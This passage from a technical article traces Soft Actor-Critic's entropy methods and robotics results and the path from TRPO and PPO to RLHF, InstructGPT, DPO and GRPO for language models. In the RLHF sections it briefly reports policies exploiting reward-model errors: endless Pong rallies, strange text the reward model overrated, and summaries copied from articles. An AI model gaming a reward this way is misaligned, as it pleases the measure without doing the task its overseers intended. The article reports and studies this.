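α rises when the entropy is below the target, which makes randomness more valuable, and falls when the entropy is above it. The target applies only to the average entropy across states, so the policy can still be nearly deterministic in some states and more random in others. α is the multiplier on a constraint, like the η in Levine and Abbeel's 2014 method.

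The default entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, so −6 for a robot with six. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, and −1 per dimension is about as random as choosing each action value uniformly from 18% of its allowed range. This default worked on all the benchmark tasks, which largely ended the need to tune the temperature by hand.

### Learning on real robots

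The same paper also tested SAC on a physical robot. Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, learned to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 time steps. GAE's two-legged robot needed roughly 300 times as many steps, though the robots and tasks were too different for a fair comparison. People still had to put Minitaur back in place when it fell or wandered off.

A three-fingered robotic hand with nine joints learned through Soft Actor-Critic to turn a valve until its coloured part pointed to the right. Training took 20 hours from camera images. It took 3 hours when the hand received the valve's position directly, compared with 7.4 hours reported for PPO in a separate study of the same task.

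Minitaur trained only on flat ground, but it could then walk on a slope, push through wooden blocks and go down steps. Haarnoja and colleagues attributed this to the entropy reward, arguing that a policy that acts randomly in training practices recovering from unusual situations. That is plausible, but they did not train a Minitaur without the entropy reward for comparison.

### Does entropy make a policy robust?

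In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) ran controlled tests and proved that maximum-entropy training maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return when an adversary can alter the environment's physics within a limited budget. The budget covered by the guarantee grows with the policy's entropy.

The guarantee has an awkward condition. To be robust for a reward r over T steps, the learner has to train on a more pessimistic reward,

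$$\bar r=\tfrac{1}{T}\log r(s,a)+H[s'|s,a],$$

whose second term measures how unpredictable the next state is. An ordinary SAC run is therefore provably robust only with respect to some other reward. An earlier result about uncertain rewards, in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), has a similar catch. For any set of possible rewards, there is a single reward that makes maximum-entropy training produce the policy with the best worst case, but the construction requires knowing that policy already.

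The tests are a more persuasive guide to practice. In one, a simulated robot learned to put a peg in a hole, and Eysenbach and Levine then searched for the worst direction to move the hole. Policies trained with and without entropy both succeeded almost every time after small shifts. When the hole moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes to the hole, while the ordinary policy always took the same one. In a task of pushing a puck, only the policy with the largest entropy weight handled large disturbances.

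Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, argue that entropy can also make SAC learn the wrong policy, however long it trains. In their toy example, the first action leads to either a good state or a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best policy is to go to the good state and choose an action that earns 1. But a policy that can take any action has log 10, or 2.3, more entropy than one confined to a tenth of them. At a temperature of 1, this outweighs the difference of 2 in reward, so the maximum-entropy policy goes to the bad state. SAC settled on the bad state, and PPO on the good one. By the same arithmetic, a temperature below about 0.85 would lead the maximum-entropy policy to the good state instead.

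Zhang and colleagues also prove that anyone can add traps like this to any task, leaving the best ordinary policy unchanged while making the maximum-entropy policy as bad as possible. The proof shows that the problem can be severe but not that it is common, though their experiments suggest that it occurs in realistic tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It learned to fly the quadrotor under simplified physics but always failed under more realistic physics, where PPO succeeded.

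Zhang and colleagues' best evidence comes from the vehicle. Just as it was about to leave its path, SAC's Q-values favoured an action that took it further off. A second critic, trained on the same data without entropy, correctly favoured braking and steering back, which showed that the entropy term, not the data, caused the error. When they let SAC use the plain critic wherever the two disagreed strongly, it mostly stopped making these mistakes, although they say the fix would be impractical for robots with many joints. The same distortion helped on three other tasks, including the hopper, where it encouraged a risky forward lean that led to a better gait.

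These findings are compatible because entropy helps when there are many ways to succeed and something may later block one of them, but hurts when success depends on a precise action at a critical moment. However, Eysenbach and Levine found robustness only at relatively large entropy weights, which also make the traps worse. Automatic temperature tuning doesn't resolve this, since it targets a fixed average entropy whatever the task requires.

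### SAC in robotics now

SAC's descendants are prominent on real robots, where data is hard to collect. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), from Levine's group, presented a system called HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and a person can take over the robot during training to correct it. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own experience. Robot arms learned to assemble a computer motherboard, fit a timing belt and whip a block out of a Jenga tower, with almost perfect success on nearly all tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Policies that only imitated the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often on average.

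HIL-SERL takes its replay buffer, entropy bonus and automatic temperature from the SAC line of work. But in Luo and colleagues' description of the method, entropy appears only in the actor's objective and not in the critic's target, so the policy is rewarded for acting randomly now but not for reaching states where it can act randomly later. Zhang and colleagues blame the reward for future randomness for SAC's failures. Leaving it out seems sensible for precise assembly, although Luo and colleagues do not give this as their reason.

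*ReF-HIL* (2026) uses the system as a baseline on five real manipulation tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) cites it in a survey of methods, which now include fine-tuning large models that turn images and instructions into robot actions.

PPO is still the usual choice in simulation, where data is easy to generate. A graphics processor can run thousands of simulated robots at once, so training time matters more than the number of samples. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) attributes PPO's dominance to its simplicity and reliable convergence. It also reports that SAC needs fewer samples but has taken longer to train because it has made poor use of parallel simulation.

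That gap is closing. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes FastSAC, a version of SAC tuned for thousands of parallel simulations, which trains a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. On four larger cards, FastSAC took much less time than PPO to learn to follow a full dance sequence. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports that a related method's policies, trained only in simulation, controlled a real Unitree G1 humanoid as it walked backwards and carried a load, partly thanks to an established procedure for varying the simulated physics.

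FastTD3, which reuses old data in the same way but has no entropy term, also achieved the 15-minute result. This and the 2018 results for the deterministic version of SAC suggest that SAC's speed comes more from reusing experience than from rewarding randomness.

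## What passed into the training of language models

TRPO and GAE reached language models through OpenAI, which Schulman cofounded in December 2015, shortly before he finished his doctorate. Levine coauthored none of the papers that brought the two methods into language model training. SAC is less directly connected, because language models are usually trained with a similar objective but not with SAC itself.

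### Learning a reward from comparisons

It is easy to program a reward for walking forward, but nobody has a formula for a good backflip or a helpful answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare a program's attempts instead. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward R:

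$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

If the two clips' rewards total 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The policy trained on the predicted rewards while people kept comparing its latest attempts.

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy with TRPO for simulated robots, using a λ of 0.97, and with another policy gradient method for Atari games. They preferred policy gradient methods because the reward changes as the reward model learns. They kept TRPO's usual settings except for the entropy bonus, which they adjusted because TRPO may explore too little when the reward is changing.

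On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. A simulated hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that took people less than an hour. People had to keep making comparisons throughout training, because when they made them all at the start, the policy sometimes exploited the reward model's mistakes. In Pong, for example, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

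In an interview with UC Berkeley's Kara Manke, Schulman called this paper the first version of RLHF that looked like what OpenAI later did for ChatGPT. But TRPO was replaceable, since any suitable reinforcement learning method can optimise a learned reward, as Christiano and colleagues point out. OpenAI soon had a simpler method than TRPO.

### PPO: a clip in place of the constraint

TRPO is complicated to implement, and it does not work with some common network designs, such as a policy and a critic that share parameters. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set out to keep its reliability while using only ordinary gradient steps. Let w be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. PPO maximises

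$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(w_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is usually 0.2.

In the earlier example, GAE estimated an action's advantage at 0.47. If the new policy makes that action 1.5 times as likely, its term in TRPO's surrogate objective is 1.5 × 0.47 = 0.705. PPO caps the term at 1.2 × 0.47 = 0.564, so making the action more than 1.2 times as likely doesn't increase the objective further. The minimum in PPO's objective makes this rule one-sided. If the advantage is −0.47 and the action has become 1.5 times as likely, the term is the full −0.705, and the gradient pushes the probability back down.

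PPO takes many gradient steps on each batch of data. It keeps GAE but collects runs in fixed-length segments, so it cuts off GAE's sum at the end of each segment and uses the critic to estimate the rewards that come after.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO's objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with an ε of 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39, partly because of a very low score on one task.

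Engstrom and colleagues got good results without PPO's clip, which suggests that it isn't essential. Their unclipped version averaged 2,867 on the walker, 2,371 on the hopper and 831 on the humanoid. These scores are somewhat below standard PPO's on the walker and hopper, about level with it on the humanoid, and higher on all three than those of clipped PPO without the coding extras.

The two results probably differ because of tuning. Schulman and colleagues used the same learning rate with and without the clip, whereas Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for each version. The policy learning rates they chose for the unclipped version were four to eight times lower than for standard PPO. Clipping therefore seems to make larger steps safe, and smaller steps can provide most of the same benefit without it.

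The clip also does not guarantee that the policy stays within a trust region. At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect and a large step can overshoot the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises tracking the KL divergence even when using the clip. In *Simple Policy Optimization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed PPO's objective to hold the ratio closer to its limit, and they report better results than PPO.

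### From robots to text

A language model is already a policy. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of one), and the model gives a probability for each possible token. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used PPO to train OpenAI's GPT-2 on a reward model learned from human comparisons of texts. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories more descriptively, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

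The policy could also earn reward by drifting into strange text that the reward model overrated. To discourage this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty for departing from the original model ρ:

$$\text{adjusted reward}=r-\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y|x)-\log\rho(y|x)\big],$$

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The average of the difference in brackets is the KL divergence of the new model π from the original.

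The penalty cannot correct a reward that is wrong about ordinary text. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles, it copied 98% of its sentences from the article. People still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, probably because some people used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to GPT-3 and to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers were making. Schulman was a coauthor. The result, InstructGPT, came from three steps:

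1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. PPO trained the imitation model to earn a high score from the reward model, with a penalty for departing from the imitation model.

The third step used a clip limit of 0.2 and a β of 0.02. If the policy gives a token a 60% probability and the imitation model gives it 30%, choosing that token lowers the reward by 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014. The critic began as a copy of the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues estimated advantages with GAE and did not discount later rewards, so γ was 1. They do not list λ among their training settings.

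Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. The gain came from all three steps, so it does not measure how much PPO or GAE contributed. Imitation alone improved considerably on GPT-3, and PPO added a further improvement.

### Two different uses of KL divergence

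TRPO limits how far the policy can move from the previous policy in one update, as measured by KL divergence, whereas RLHF penalises the policy's KL divergence from a fixed reference model throughout training. RLHF's penalty is easy to mistake for TRPO's constraint because both use KL divergence to keep one policy close to another.

A limit on each update still allows a large total change, because small steps add up. Under TRPO's usual limit of 0.01, a policy that starts with a 50/50 choice can reach 90/10 in about seven updates without breaking the limit, and then keep going. RLHF's penalty would grow the whole way, because it always measures the distance from the original 50/50. InstructGPT used PPO's clip to restrain each update and a KL penalty to restrain the total change.

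TRPO's limit keeps estimates from the old policy's data accurate without changing which policy is best. But RLHF's penalty changes the goal. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves fluency and variety.

RLHF's penalty is closer in purpose to Levine and Abbeel's 2014 constraint, which kept a controller where a learned model of the physics was valid. But their constraint moved with each new controller, and Ziegler and colleagues say they took the idea for the penalty from papers by Natasha Jaques and colleagues in 2017 and 2019.

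### How RLHF resembles SAC

RLHF's objective contains an entropy bonus. Writing out the KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]+\beta H(\pi).$$

This is a maximum-entropy objective with temperature β, in which the reward also favours answers with high probability under the reference model. Levine and Abbeel used the same algebra in 2014 to turn their constraint into an entropy bonus. Ziegler and colleagues write that the penalty "plays the role of an entropy bonus".

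The best policy for this objective is the reference model with each answer reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 80% and another 20%, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With a β of 1, the best policy gives the better answer only 40%. With a β of 0.1, it gives it more than 99.9%. If the reference model had been 50/50, a β of 1 would give 73%, exactly as in the earlier SAC example. A uniform reference model drops out of the formula and leaves SAC's exp(Q/α), with the reward of a whole answer in place of Q.

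No one would use a uniform reference model for language, because it would make random strings of tokens as likely as readable text. The reference model provides nearly everything that makes the output readable, and SAC has no equivalent.

The algorithms also differ. SAC learns Q from a large store of past experience, while InstructGPT learned V and generated new answers for each batch. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training to reach a target KL divergence, much as SAC adjusts its temperature to reach a target entropy. This similarity is not evidence that the idea came from SAC, because the PPO paper had already tested a self-adjusting KL penalty in 2017, before SAC had automatic temperature adjustment.

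Both objectives come from older theory, which Levine (2018) reviews in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. In this theory, a variable records whether each step was "optimal", with a probability proportional to exp(reward). Inferring which actions are likely, given that every step was optimal, leads to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Levine assumes that all actions are equally likely beforehand, but notes that any other starting distribution can be included in the reward, as the reference model is in the equation above.

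Levine says the connection is not new, and credits Emanuel Todorov, Brian Ziebart, Bert Kappen and Marc Toussaint, among others. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) calls the review a key reference that continues Todorov's work, but also criticises the approach. Levine's role was therefore to unify and explain the theory, and to build algorithms such as SAC on it.

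### Direct Preference Optimization

The formula for the best policy also led to a way of doing without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Z is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of a comparison between two answers. DPO can therefore adjust the language model directly until the implied rewards predict people's choices. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, then with a β of 1 the implied rewards predict that people will choose the preferred answer 80% of the time.

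DPO keeps RLHF's reference model and objective but does without a separate reward model, a critic, GAE and PPO's clipping. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. These tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, show that PPO was not essential for learning from comparisons at that scale.

Rafailov and colleagues use the control-as-inference framework from Levine's review to explain why PPO can be unstable in RLHF. In their analysis, β log Z is the *soft value* of the reference model, the same kind of quantity that SAC's critic estimates. Leaving it out does not change the best policy, but it can make the policy gradient very noisy. The ideas behind SAC therefore help explain RLHF, although RLHF does not use SAC's algorithm.

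### Levine's own work on language models

Levine's group has also trained language models directly, with methods that reuse old data as SAC does. Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), by Charlie Snell, Levine and colleagues, learns value functions from a fixed collection of text and uses them to steer a language model towards tokens with a higher expected return. *From r to Q* (2024), which treats a language model trained with DPO as a Q-function, cites ILQL. ArCHer (2024) is for conversations and other tasks with several turns. Its critic learns from stored experience how good each whole message was, and a policy gradient then trains the model to choose the tokens within a message.

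These two methods are closer to SAC than InstructGPT was, but neither became the standard. *TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) describes PPO-style clipping as the standard choice for reward-based training of language models.

### What remains in current methods

Much recent work trains models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so no reward model is needed. The companies with the strongest models generally don't disclose their full training algorithms, so the rest of this section describes published methods.

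One of the most popular variants of PPO is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO keeps PPO's clip but drops the critic, which takes a lot of memory and compute when it is a large language model. It generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer in four is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer is then 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and uses each result as the advantage of every token in that answer.

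GRPO has no critic, so it does not use GAE. Its advantage estimate is like GAE with γ and λ both set to 1, except that the baseline is the average reward for the prompt rather than a value for each point in the answer. This avoids bias from a bad critic, but it does not identify which tokens made an answer succeed, so a useless paragraph in a correct proof gets the same credit as the rest.

Restoring the critic brings back GAE's trade-off in an extreme form. With a gamma of 1 and a λ of 0.95, only 0.6% of a reward at the end of an answer reaches a token 100 positions earlier. At 1,000 tokens, almost nothing is left, and the training signal for early tokens depends entirely on the critic's estimates. Two methods from 2025 that use a critic, VC-PPO and VAPO, change GAE to address this. VC-PPO trains the critic with a λ of 1, so that the final reward reaches every token in full, but keeps a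 lower λ for the policy. VAPO also raises the policy's λ for longer answers.

Other researchers have returned to TRPO's explicit limit. PPO's clip depends only on the probability ratio for the token the model chose, which is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, the ratio is 1.5 and the clip applies, although the KL divergence is only about 0.0001. If another token's probability rises from 80% to 95%, the ratio is 1.19 and the clip does not apply, although the divergence is about 0.14, more than a thousand times larger.

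TROLL, the method of Becker and colleagues, limits the KL divergence at each token position separately. When the new policy exceeds the limit at a position, TROLL replaces its probabilities there with a blend of the old and new ones that is just inside the limit. The blend still responds to changes in the network, so the model keeps learning from these tokens, whereas PPO's clip cuts off their gradient. Doing this for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens would take too much computation, but 5 to 10 tokens usually hold more than 99.99% of the probability, so TROLL ignores most of the rest.

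Replacing the clip with TROLL raised success rates by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in programming, in tests with GRPO's advantages and several models from the Qwen family. TROLL also helped when Becker and colleagues estimated advantages in other ways, including PPO's, and it made training stable for some models that failed to learn with clipping. These results are good evidence that the method of limiting each update matters for language models, even though a low learning rate could often replace the clip on simulated robots. They support TRPO's original idea more than its algorithm, since TROLL uses neither the average limit nor the conjugate gradient method.
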